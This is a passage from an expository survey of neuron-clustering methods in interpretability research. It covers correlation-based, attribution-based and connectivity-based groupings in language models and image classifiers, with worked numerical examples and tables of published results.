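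The result for another model, Pythia 1B, on ordinary text is more convincing, because the correct token's score fell far more than it did for any of the five random sets. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Xu found a cluster in OLMoE that matched known types of head better than chance, but removing that cluster improved the model's predictions.

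Deng, Hu and colleagues, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, report a positive result closer to factual knowledge. They group features from a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that re-expresses a model's activations as a longer list of units, only a few of which are active at once. Using a handful of prompts, they found groups of co-active features for concepts such as countries and relations such as "capital city". Ablating a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying one produced counterfactual answers. Shared activity can therefore lead researchers to groups that affect a model's output, at least for attention heads and these learned features, but OLMoE shows why they should check by ablation.

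### What drives a neuron and what it affects

Correlation compares the inputs that activate neurons, which Lange and colleagues call an upstream measure of similarity. A downstream measure compares the neurons' effects on the output. Suppose a language model contains these three neurons:

| Neuron | Active on text about | Raises the score of |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ireland | "Dublin" |
| B | Ireland | "Irish" |
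| C | James Joyce | "Dublin" |

An upstream measure groups neuron A with neuron B, while a downstream measure groups A with C. Neither pair is obviously the group that stores the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland.

One of the downstream measures takes the derivative of every output with respect to each neuron. It multiplies the two neurons' derivatives output by output, adds up the products, averages over the inputs and takes the absolute value:

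$$S_{ij}=\frac1K\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_o\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j}\right| .$$

$K$ is the number of inputs, $h_i$ the activation of neuron $i$ and $y_o$ the score of output $o$. If the outputs are "Dublin" and "Irish", the derivatives might be (1, 0) for A and C, and (0, 1) for B. A and C then have a similarity of 1, while A and B have a similarity of 0.

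Lange and colleagues compared two upstream and two downstream measures, each in a raw and a normalised form, in 249 small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the researchers clustered each layer separately with each of the eight measures. The upstream clusterings largely agreed with one another, as did the downstream ones, but the two groups agreed little with each other, although the researchers had expected broad agreement. Training narrowed this gap only slightly.

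They also found that training with dropout made the units much easier to cluster, because it turned some of them into near-copies of one another. Near-copies would be highly correlated and have similar effects, and either one would probably be enough on its own to produce an answer.

These networks are much smaller than a language model, and digit recognition may not divide naturally into modules, but the conceptual problem is the same. One way to deal with it is to require both kinds of similarity. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each prompt, a neuron gets an input profile, which records how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and an output profile, which records how much the neuron contributed to the scores of the five most likely next tokens.

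For two neurons, let $p$ be the cosine similarity of their input profiles and $q$ that of their output profiles, with negative values replaced by zero. Their overall similarity on a prompt is the harmonic mean $2pq/(p+q)$, which is high only if both $p$ and $q$ are high. For example, if $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5. Arora and colleagues average the overall similarity across the prompts on which both neurons pass an importance threshold, and then cluster the neurons.

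Arora and colleagues tried the method on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Earlier researchers had grouped the relevant units by hand and concluded that the model first recalls the state and then its capital. With 16 clusters, only 0.1% of neuron pairs within clusters had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for k-means on the two profiles joined together. The low rate is partly by design, because the method gives neurons with opposite effects a similarity of zero.

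The 16 clusters weren't sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which compares how close each neuron is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one, was 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. It rose to 0.19 with 64 clusters. The clusters may still be useful for describing how the model reaches an answer, but these figures give little reason to think that the neurons fall into 16 natural groups.

### Clustering neurons by a single score

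Some methods use much less information about each neuron. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) looks for neurons in GPT-2 large that represent concepts such as hate speech or gender stereotypes. It runs 2,000 example sentences through the model and averages the final-layer vectors into one concept vector. It then feeds this vector to the model as if it were a token, records a single activation for every MLP neuron, and clusters the neurons by this number alone using k-means. It ranks the clusters by a separate importance score, which measures how much removing a neuron changes the probabilities of words related to the concept.

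When each neuron has a single score, k-means can only split the neurons into ranges of that score. For example, it would group scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 2.0, 2.1 and 5.0 into the clusters {0.1, 0.2, 0.3}, {2.0, 2.1} and {5.0}. The neurons at 2.0 and 2.1 would share a cluster even if they were in different layers, responded to different texts and promoted opposite words. Two neurons that depend on each other would be in different clusters if their scores were 0.3 and 5.0.

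The clusters are score bands, meaning groups of neurons whose scores fall in the same range, and clustering the importance scores themselves would also produce bands. The knowledge-neuron method selects a band too, made up of everything above a threshold, and k-means differs only in how it chooses the cut-off points. A score band can be a reasonable list of candidates, but forming it does not test whether the neurons work together.

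Kavuri and colleagues also removed whole clusters and tested whether the model could still tell a person's gender from a short biography. These are some of the results, along with those for neurons that they selected individually for their effect on masculine or feminine words:

| Neurons removed | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| Cluster of 2 (top-ranked) | 87.9% | 52.3% | 70.1% |
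| Cluster of 10 | 63.7% | 40.8% | 52.2% |
| Cluster of 33 | 42.7% | 40.5% | 41.6% |
| Cluster of 100 | 16.8% | 9.7% | 13.3% |
| 11 "male" neurons, selected individually | 5.0% | 99.2% | 52.1% |
| 11 "female" neurons, selected individually | 96.5% | 2.9% | 49.7% |

The cluster labels are ambiguous. The discussion of the results treats the numbers as counts of neurons removed, but the method description refers to varying the number of clusters.

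The results for the larger clusters are also odd. The test has only two possible answers, so a model that always gave the same one would average 50% accuracy. Removing 11 individually selected neurons had almost exactly this effect. But an accuracy of 13% means that the model chose the wrong gender about 87% of the time. Kavuri and colleagues suggest that the removed neurons link gender to pronouns, which could explain a fall to 50% but not one to 13%.

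Without results for random groups of the same size, we can't tell whether these clusters do more damage than random groups would. Neurons chosen individually had a much more selective effect, so clustering had no apparent benefit in this experiment.

### Neurons that repeatedly matter together

Shilov and colleagues, whose method found the six neurons that make the word after "an" begin with a vowel, use a different criterion. They look for neurons that keep mattering for the same predictions. To do this, they score every neuron at the last token of each prompt. If $h$ is the neuron's activation and $\hat y$ the model's most likely next token, the score is

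$$\left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h}\right| .$$

An activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 give a score of 0.6. The score is high only if the neuron is active and the prediction is sensitive to it. Because the score uses the gradient at a single point, it can miss a neuron whose effect has levelled off, a problem that integrated gradients solves. The score is fast to compute because running the model once forwards and once backwards is enough to score all the neurons.

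Shilov and colleagues checked the scores against neurons in layer 18 that other researchers had linked to arithmetic. The 40 neurons with the highest average scores included 17 of the 28 linked to ordinary addition and 14 of the 15 linked to questions about weekdays. Forty random neurons from that layer would include, on average, fewer than one of these known neurons.

For each prompt, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, 150 in total. Even a layer that hardly affected the prediction supplied five neurons. They did this for ten million prompts, half from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web pages, plus a smaller set aimed at particular behaviors.

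The next step is to build a graph in which each node is a neuron and each link joins two neurons that appear together in these lists unusually often. Raw counts would mislead, because two neurons that each appear in many lists will often coincide by chance. Shilov and colleagues therefore convert each count into a z-score that allows for how common the two neurons are. They describe the calculation in words, and a simple formula that fits the description is

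$$z=\frac{n_{AB}-E}{\sqrt{E}},\qquad E=\frac{n_A\,n_B}{N},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of prompts on which each neuron makes the list, $n_{AB}$ is the number on which both do, and $N$ is the number of prompts.

Suppose that, out of ten million prompts, neuron A is on the list for 10,000 and neuron B for 20,000. By chance, both would be on the list for about 20 prompts. If both are on it for 65, the z-score is $(65-20)/\sqrt{20}$, or about 10. Neurons C and D are each on the list for a million prompts, and both are on it for 100,500. Chance alone would produce about 100,000, so the z-score is only 1.6. Shilov and colleagues require a z-score of at least 8, so they link A and B but not C and D.

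They also require at least five coincidences. Two neurons that each appear on only 100 prompts should coincide by chance on 0.001 prompts on average, so even one coincidence would give a z-score of over 30.

This correction doesn't remove every misleading link. Suppose two neurons matter only in mathematical text, which makes up a quarter of the prompts, and each makes the list on 10,000 of those prompts independently of the other. Both will make the list on about 40 prompts (10,000 × 10,000 / 2.5 million). But the formula doesn't account for topic and gives an expected count of only ten, so the z-score is about 9.5, enough for a link. A link may therefore show only that two neurons matter in the same kind of text, so the later ablation tests are essential.

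To find groups in the graph, Shilov and colleagues use Leiden, a community-detection algorithm. It repeatedly moves nodes between groups, checks that each group holds together, and then treats the groups as single nodes to see whether any should merge. In the version they use, a group's score is the total weight of its internal links minus a penalty $\gamma$ for every pair of members. Suppose the link between A and B has a weight of 200, while those from A to C and from B to C have a weight of 90 each. The scores are then:

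| Penalty $\gamma$ | A, B and C together | A and B together, C alone | All separate | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 188 | 136 | 0 | All three together |
| 128 | −4 | 72 | 0 | A and B together |
| 256 | −388 | −56 | 0 | All separate |

The penalty $\gamma$ sets the method's resolution. Shilov and colleagues used six values from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the results, keeping communities of up to 128 neurons. They also removed the 17 "always on" neurons. For any one value of $\gamma$, a neuron can belong to only one community, even if it serves several purposes in the model.

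### How many predictions the communities explain

Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on another ten million prompts, or nearly nine million after removing duplicates. For 10.3% of the prompts, they found a community that passed the necessity and sufficiency tests in at least one layer. For 8.7%, a single community passed in at least four layers at once, and for 3.3%, in at least twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons covered about 6.7% of the prompts. These communities explain what certain layers contribute to a prediction, not the whole prediction.

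Some of these successes may be luck, because each prompt gives thousands of communities, and many subsets of each one's layers, a chance to pass. Shuffled communities have the same sizes and layers as the real ones and contain each neuron as often, but they covered only about 3% of prompts. Most of the 10.3% therefore seems to depend on which neurons the method groups together.

The method leaves nearly 90% of prompts unexplained. Their predictions may depend on larger groups of neurons, or the method may miss some small groups. For example, it scores and ablates neurons only at the last token. In "The capital of Ireland is", that token is "is", so the method misses neurons that contribute at "Ireland". This could be a serious limitation for facts. Arora and colleagues found that, in ordinary web text, the neuron in Llama's first layer that contributed most to the next token's score was at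 an earlier position more than half the time.

The figure for shuffled communities comes from a smaller run with a million prompts. In that run, Shilov and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the top five neurons per layer, but kept the rest of the method the same.

| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
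| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Activation × gradient, communities shuffled | 2.91% |

All three scores without gradients did slightly worse than the shuffled communities, which had an advantage because they still consisted of neurons selected by activation and gradient. Shuffling the activation-only communities would be a fairer test of whether clustering neurons by their activations is better than grouping them at random. If those shuffled groups covered only 0.5% of prompts, for example, the clustering would have increased coverage about fivefold.

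The experiment also doesn't test whether neurons' activations are correlated. It links two neurons if they are often among the five most active in their layers on the same prompts, so it would miss two neurons whose activations are perfectly correlated but moderate. The result is therefore weak evidence about the modules that Yu and colleagues found, or about clusters of correlated neurons in general.

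It does show that strong activation is a poor guide to which neurons matter for the next token. This agrees with the original knowledge-neuron experiment, in which zeroing neurons chosen by activation alone did little damage. Activation still helps, since multiplying the gradient by it raised coverage from 6.31% to 9.94%. But finding the groups a prediction depends on will probably require measuring the neurons' effect on the output as well as their activation.

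## How are neurons grouped by how they are connected?

All the methods described so far run a model on text and record what its neurons do. Another option is to look at the weights and group neurons that are strongly connected. If a few neurons send most of their output to one another and little to the rest of the network, they may do part of the network's computation on their own. Researchers developed this approach on small networks that classify images, where it's much clearer what a connection is than in a transformer.

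### Turning a network into a graph

In the simplest image classifiers, each neuron receives a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer, so each weight connects a particular pair of neurons. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) uses these weights to turn the network into a graph. Each neuron, input pixel and output is a node. Nodes in adjacent layers are joined by an edge whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them, so weights of 3 and −3 both give an edge of strength 3. Neurons in the same layer have no edges between them, so they can only end up in the same cluster through their edges to neighbouring layers.

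Some image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. For these networks, each node is a channel, made up of all the units that share a filter. The strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute values of the weights from one channel to the other.

### The normalized cut

A good division of the graph puts strong edges inside clusters and weak edges between them. Filan and colleagues measure this with the normalized cut, or n-cut. Let $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ be the total strength of the edges that lead out of cluster $X_i$. The degree of a neuron is the total strength of its edges, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the degrees in the cluster. Then

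$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)} .$$

Suppose four neurons form a chain A–B–C–D whose edges have strengths 5, 1 and 4. The neurons' degrees are then 5, 6, 5 and 4. Splitting the chain in the middle cuts an edge of strength 1 and leaves volumes of 11 and 9, so the n-cut is 1/11 + 1/9, or about 0.20. Splitting off A cuts an edge of strength 5 and leaves volumes of 5 and 15, so the n-cut is 1 + 1/3, or about 1.33. The middle split is better because its n-cut is lower.

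Dividing by volume penalizes cuts that split off tiny clusters. Suppose a fifth neuron, E, is attached to D by an edge of strength 0.5. If we counted only the strength of the severed edges, the best cut would now isolate E. But E has no other edges, so its term in the n-cut is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the total is about 1.02. Cutting between B and C still gives an n-cut of only about 0.19.

Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's edge strength that leads outside it. For the four-neuron chain split in the middle, this share is about 10%.

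### Spectral clustering

Even 100 neurons can be split into two groups in about $6\times10^{29}$ ways, so checking them all is impossible. Spectral clustering finds an approximate answer by solving an easier problem. It gives each neuron $i$ a number $x_i$ and chooses the numbers so that strongly connected neurons get similar ones. If $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $d_i$ is the degree of neuron $i$, this means minimising

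$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}A_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i x_i^2}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i d_i x_i=0 .$$

The condition on the right rules out giving every neuron the same number, which would otherwise be a perfect but useless solution. The best numbers come from an eigenvector of the normalized Laplacian, $D^{-1}(D-A)$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. Computers can find this eigenvector quickly.

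For the chain, the numbers are 1.00 for A, 0.82 for B, −1.00 for C and −1.22 for D, up to an overall scale. Splitting the chain at the gap between B and C gives the right groups. The minimum is about 0.18, and no division of the chain into two groups can have a lower n-cut. To find $k$ clusters, the algorithm uses $k$ eigenvectors, which give each neuron $k$ coordinates, and then groups the points by k-means.

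Arora and colleagues, who cluster MLP neurons in Llama by the similarity of their inputs and effects, found that the normalization in spectral clustering made the clusters more even in size. With 16 clusters, the standard deviation of the cluster sizes was 0.34 times the average size with normalization and 1.91 times without it.

### Are trained networks more clustered than shuffled ones?

Any network with uneven weights will have some divisions that are better than others. Filan and colleagues tested whether training produces more clustering than uneven weights alone would. They shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times, clustered each shuffled network, and compared its n-cut with that of the trained network.

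The table gives results for networks that Filan and colleagues pruned by removing the weakest connections until 90% of the weights were zero. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of small photographs. The MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and VGG is a larger convolutional network. L1 and L2 are penalties on large weights during training. There were five networks of each kind, each divided into 12 clusters.

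| Network and training | N-cut | Average n-cut, shuffled | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST, L2 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST, L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST, dropout | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
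| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The ordinary MLPs were reliably but only slightly more clustered than their shuffled versions. On average, 74% of a cluster's edge strength led outside it, compared with 77% after shuffling. Dropout lowered the 74% to 70%. These clusters are still far from separate modules. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes its networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

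The result also doesn't hold for every network. Pruned small convolutional networks were less clustered than their shuffled versions. The 2020 version reports the same for some MLPs trained on CIFAR-10. Without dropout, only one of ten had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffles, and five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten had a lower n-cut than all of theirs.

The very low n-cuts of some shuffled networks are hard to interpret. Filan and colleagues found that trained networks occasionally had an n-cut near zero because a few neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. When this happened with the L2 penalty, they retrained the network until it had a higher n-cut. Nearly disconnected groups might also explain the value of 2.72 in the table, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about how clustered the trained networks are.

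The result also depends on the number of clusters. None of 40 pruned MLPs beat all 320 of their shuffles with two clusters, but 37 did with four and all 40 did with seven.

Larger networks gave more consistent results. Filan and colleagues tested six public models trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions. But some of the differences were tiny. ResNet-50's n-cut was 4.125, compared with an average of 4.185 after shuffling.

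### Why do networks become clustered?

One possible explanation is that different parts of the network do different jobs. To test this, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on pairs of digits placed side by side. Some networks had to add the two digits and give the last digit of the sum, so they could process each half separately and then combine the results. Others received two examples of the same digit and had to name it. After pruning, the n-cut was lower than in shuffled versions of the same networks by 0.72 for the adding networks and 0.11 for the naming networks.

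Another experiment went against this explanation. Filan and colleagues mixed MNIST with pictures of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If separate parts handled the two kinds of picture, a network trained on both should be more clustered than a network trained on either one alone. Instead, its n-cut was between those of the two single-task networks.

Clustering seems to depend on the network learning something. When Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 random images with random labels, the networks learned nothing and were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. With only 3,000 such images, the ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and each was more clustered than all of its shuffled versions.

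But networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in how clustered they are. Before training, Filan and colleagues randomly assigned the hidden neurons to ten groups and weakened the connections between groups. After training on MNIST and pruning, these networks had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 without the weakening, and an accuracy of 98.3%, compared with 98.4%. The task was the same, so a low n-cut can reflect a network's initial weights as well as what it had to learn.

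In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) added a training penalty that favours clusters with little interaction, after finding that spectral clustering of ordinary pre-trained models gives "highly enmeshed clusters". According to one version of their abstract, the penalty led to smaller circuits (the sets of units involved in a given computation), but they found no increase in task specialisation, so better-separated clusters are not necessarily more specialised.

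### Do the clusters matter more than random groups?

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, removed these clusters to find out whether they do anything. They formed clusters in four ways. The graph's edges were either weights or squared correlations between neurons' activations, and the clustering covered either the whole network at once or one layer at a time, together with its neighbouring layers. They then divided the whole-network clusters by layer and compared removing each resulting group with removing 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

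Hod and colleagues summarise the comparison in two numbers. One is the Fisher statistic, an average over clusters that shows whether unusually many of them rank near the top for damage to the network's accuracy. A cluster that does more damage than all 19 random groups scores about 3.69, and one that does less than all of them scores about 0.03. If clusters were no different from random groups, the average would be about 0.98.

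The effect measure instead describes the typical cluster. If a cluster lowers accuracy by $x$ and its random counterparts lower it by $\mu$ on average, the cluster's effect measure is $2x/(x+\mu)$. This is 1.2 for a cluster that does 1.5 times as much damage as its random counterparts, and 0.67 for one that does half as much. The table gives the Fisher statistic, followed by the average effect measure in brackets.

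| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 (1.12) | 2.05 (1.06) | 1.46 (0.88) | 1.69 (0.93) |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.29 (0.84) | 1.10 (0.81) | 1.73 (1.08) | 1.46 (0.94) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 (0.68) | 1.15 (0.81) | 1.40 (0.93) | 1.56 (0.96) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 (1.21) | 2.15 (1.17) | 1.89 (1.13) | 1.66 (1.06) |
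| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 (0.93) | 1.29 (0.97) | 1.30 (0.98) | 1.31 (0.98) |

Neither weight-based nor activation-based clustering did better overall. Clustering by weights did better in the MLP and VGG-16, clustering by activations did better in the small convolutional network, and the other two networks showed no consistent difference. Hod and colleagues were somewhat surprised by this, because weight-based clustering uses no information about how the network behaves on images. Clustering the whole network at once also had no clear advantage over clustering each layer separately.

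All the Fisher statistics are above 0.98, but 13 of the 20 effect measures are below 1. This is possible because the Fisher statistic gives a few very damaging clusters a lot of weight. If four clusters out of ten did more damage than all their random counterparts and the other six did less than all of theirs, the statistic would still be about 1.49. Clustering by connections seems useful for finding some important groups, but a randomly chosen cluster may well matter less than a random group of neurons.

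Selectivity is more relevant than total damage to the question of where facts are stored. The closest equivalent in these experiments is whether removing a cluster harms recognition of some classes much more than others. Hod and colleagues measured the gap between the most and least affected classes. By the effect measure, this gap was smaller for clusters than for random groups in all 20 cases. In VGG-16, removing clusters did more damage than removing random groups, but the damage was spread more evenly across classes. The main exception was VGG on CIFAR-10 with weights and whole-network clustering, where the Fisher statistic for the gap was 2.12, so some clusters were unusually selective even though the typical one was not.

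### Connections between neurons in a transformer

This method can't be applied directly to language models, because no weight directly connects MLP neurons in different layers of a transformer. Each neuron reads from the residual stream and adds to it, and one neuron affects another only through this shared vector. To build a graph of neurons, researchers therefore have to compute the connections.

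The simplest way is to multiply one neuron's output vector by a later neuron's input vector:

$$c_{ij}=k_j\cdot v_i .$$

If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$, it adds $a_i c_{ij}$ to the dot product that determines neuron $j$'s activation, ignoring the rescaling of the residual stream and whatever the layers in between do with neuron $i$'s output. For example, if neuron $i$ has output vector (0, 4) and activation 0.5, it raises the dot product of a later neuron with input vector (1, 2) by 4 and lowers that of one with input vector (3, −1) by 2. A gated neuron has two input vectors, so each connection to it has two values, which a clustering method must combine.

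The resulting graph is also much denser than those of Filan and colleagues, whose pruned networks had mostly zero weights. Nearly all of the 105 billion pairs of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are in different layers, and almost none of these pairs will have a product of exactly zero. Two random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of around ±0.016, so most of the edges may be little more than noise, and anyone who clusters the graph has to decide which ones to keep.

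Yu and Ananiadou use products of this kind to trace how a model reaches an answer. They start from "value neurons", which directly raise the answer's probability, and look for "query neurons", which help activate the value neurons. For each value neuron, they take the dot product of its input vector with what each earlier neuron adds to the residual stream, which is the earlier neuron's output vector times its activation. The score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the weights.

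One experiment treated units inside attention heads as value neurons and looked for the early MLP neurons that activated them. Removing the 1,000 highest-scoring query neurons for each prompt lowered the correct answer's probability by 95% on average in both GPT-2 large and Llama-7B, while removing 1,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.1%. This shows that the products can lead to neurons that affect the answer, but random neurons are a weak baseline, and scoring by activation alone might also have beaten it.

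The query neurons also varied a lot from prompt to prompt. In Llama-7B, only one neuron was among the top 300 query neurons in more than half of the prompts about capitals, compared with 18 for value neurons. This could be because query neurons are specific to individual facts or because the ranking is unstable. Yu and Ananiadou did not cluster the query neurons, so the experiment doesn't show whether they form groups.

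More recent work suggests that the products contain real structure. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) compares each neuron's output vector with its input vector, after adjusting the input vector for the neuron's nonlinear function and the rescaling of the residual stream. A neuron whose output vector points against its input vector partly cancels the signal that activated it. In the paper's models with 405 million parameters, 83% of neurons were like this after training, compared with half before.

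Oh and colleagues also ran a test similar to Filan and colleagues' shuffling. They kept all the input and output vectors in a layer but randomly reassigned the output vectors to different neurons 999 times. On one measure, inputs and outputs matched more closely in every trained model than in any of the reassigned versions. They also found that most neurons act mainly through neurons in later layers and few have a visible direct effect on the next token's score, which would make links between neurons an important part of how these models work. But the shuffling test is about which vectors belong together within a neuron, and does not show that neurons form clusters.

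### Recent graphs of language models

Few researchers seem to have clustered a transformer's MLP neurons by such products alone. *A Path Already Walked* (2026) borrows a distinction from neuroscience that helps sort the alternatives. Structural connectivity comes from the weights, functional connectivity from correlated activity, and effective connectivity from interventions or from estimates of how one unit affects another. The paper argues that researchers should state which kind of connectivity a graph represents and which random graphs they compare it with.

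*The Connectome of a Large Language Model* builds its graphs from features that are active together in two small Gemma 3 models. The nodes are 16,384 features per MLP layer, taken from transcoders, which are additional networks that imitate an MLP layer using units that are rarely active. Despite the title, these graphs are closer to the correlation methods than to a map of the model's connections.

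In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues trace effective connections between MLP neurons. For a particular prompt, their method produces a graph whose edges estimate how much one neuron contributes to another. Unlike the product of two MLP neurons' weights, these estimates can include effects that pass through attention.

The clustering method that Arora and colleagues later built on this groups neurons only by their similarity and doesn't use the edges. In the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, neurons related to "Texas" may strongly activate neurons that promote "Austin", but the two sets belong to different clusters because they do different things. Clustering by similarity groups neurons that contribute to the same step in recalling a fact, whereas clustering by connection strength could group neurons from successive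 steps.

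## How does neuronal topology clustering search for the neurons behind one fact?

*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a single fact, whereas most of the methods described so far look for groups that matter across many prompts. Its method, neuronal topology clustering, takes the fact's knowledge neurons, groups them by the strength of their connections, and keeps the groups that can produce the answer on their own.

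### From pairs of neurons to sets of neurons

In their 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues defined degeneracy by what happens when one suppresses neurons. Let $N$ be all the knowledge neurons of a fact, and $\mathrm{Prob}(X)$ the answer's probability when, of these neurons, only those in $X$ are active. A set $d$ of knowledge neurons is degenerate if

$$\mathrm{Prob}(N)-\mathrm{Prob}(N\setminus S)\le T_{\text{low}}\ \text{ for every proper subset } S \text{ of } d,$$

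$$\mathrm{Prob}(N)-\mathrm{Prob}(N\setminus d)> T_{\text{high}} .$$

Suppressing only part of the set barely lowers the probability of the answer, but suppressing all of it lowers the probability a lot. Suppose the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.30 and the answer has a probability of 0.80. Two neurons form a degenerate pair if suppressing either one alone leaves a probability of at least 0.75 and suppressing both leaves less than 0.50.

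Chen and colleagues searched only for pairs, but a footnote in the 2023 paper points out that each member of a pair could itself be a set of neurons, and the 2025 definition takes up this idea. A base degenerate component is a set of knowledge neurons that is enough to express the fact. A fact's degenerate knowledge neurons are the collection of all its base degenerate components, so despite the name, the term refers to a collection of sets. If the collection is $D=\{B_1,\dots,B_s\}$, then Chen and colleagues require that, for every component $B_i$,

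$$\mathrm{Prob}(D)\approx\mathrm{Prob}(B_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Prob}(\emptyset)\ll\mathrm{Prob}(B_i).$$

The model should do about as well with any one component active as with all of them active, and it should fail when none is active. A degenerate pair from the 2023 paper corresponds to a collection of two components with one neuron each.

In the paper's illustration, seven knowledge neurons, $a$ to $g$, store the fact that Delta was the dominant variant of COVID-19. The components $\{a,b,e,f\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ can each express it. The first also helps to store the capital of China, and the second the capital of the United States. These additional roles distinguish degeneracy from redundancy, but neither of the two conditions involves other facts. Two sets of neurons that can substitute for each other but have no other role would satisfy both conditions, so the method can't distinguish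 degeneracy from redundancy.

### The steps of the algorithm

The algorithm starts by finding the fact's knowledge neurons with a variant of integrated gradients from the 2023 paper. The variant changes the baseline from zero to the neuron's activation when an end-of-text marker replaces one word in the prompt. The algorithm repeats the calculation for each word, adds up each neuron's scores, and keeps the neurons whose totals exceed a threshold.

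It then assigns a distance to every pair of these neurons:

| Position of the two neurons | Distance |
|---|---|
| Adjacent layers, connected by a weight $w$ | $1/\lvert w\rvert$ |
| Two or more layers apart | Length of the shortest path through other knowledge neurons |
| Same layer | Infinite |

Strong connections give short distances, whether they are positive or negative. Chen and colleagues set the distance between neurons in the same layer to infinity because information in a transformer flows between layers. The first rule assumes that a single weight connects two neurons in adjacent layers, which is not the case in a transformer.

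Next, the algorithm raises a distance threshold $R$ from zero. Neurons start out separate, and clusters merge when $R$ reaches the distance between them. The algorithm records the value $R_1$ at which each cluster forms and $R_2$ at which it merges with another neuron or cluster. The difference $R_2-R_1$ is the cluster's persistence. Chen and colleagues expect tightly connected neurons to store knowledge together, and they take high persistence as a sign of this.

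The final collection contains the clusters that have more than half the persistence of the most persistent cluster and for which the answer's probability is at least 0.3 when the cluster is active. Chen and colleagues chose both thresholds after trying others, which could have biased the results. Using the answer's probability to select the clusters could also have biased the results.

### Working through four neurons

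Suppose a fact has four knowledge neurons. A is in layer 3, B and C are in layer 4, and D is in layer 5. Their weights and distances are:

| Pair | Weight | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 2 |
| C and D | 0.25 | 4 |
| A and C | −0.1 | 10 |
| B and D | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| A and D | None (two layers apart) | 14, by way of C |
| B and C | None (same layer) | Infinite |

The path from A to D through C has length 10 + 4 = 14, slightly shorter than the path through B (2 + 12.5 = 14.5).

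As $R$ rises, A and B merge at 2, C and D merge at 4, and the two pairs merge at 10. The cluster {A, B} lasts from 2 to 10, so its persistence is 8. The cluster {C, D} lasts from 4 to 10, so its persistence is 6. The cut-off is half of 8, which is 4, so both clusters pass.

The cluster of all four neurons never merges with anything, so its persistence is infinite. One has to leave it out, or the cut-off would also be infinite and no cluster could exceed it. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they handle this. The problem is worse if a fact's knowledge neurons fall into two sets with no path between them. The two sets would never merge, so both would have infinite persistence, even though they might be the best candidates.

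Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.70 with all four neurons active, 0.62 with only A and B, 0.35 with only C and D, and 0.10 with none. Both clusters reach the 0.3 cut-off, so the algorithm returns the collection {{A, B}, {C, D}}. But 0.35 is only half of 0.70, so {C, D} hardly satisfies the definition's requirement that each component do about as well as the whole collection. The fixed cut-off is easier to apply but doesn't guarantee that the clusters meet the definition.

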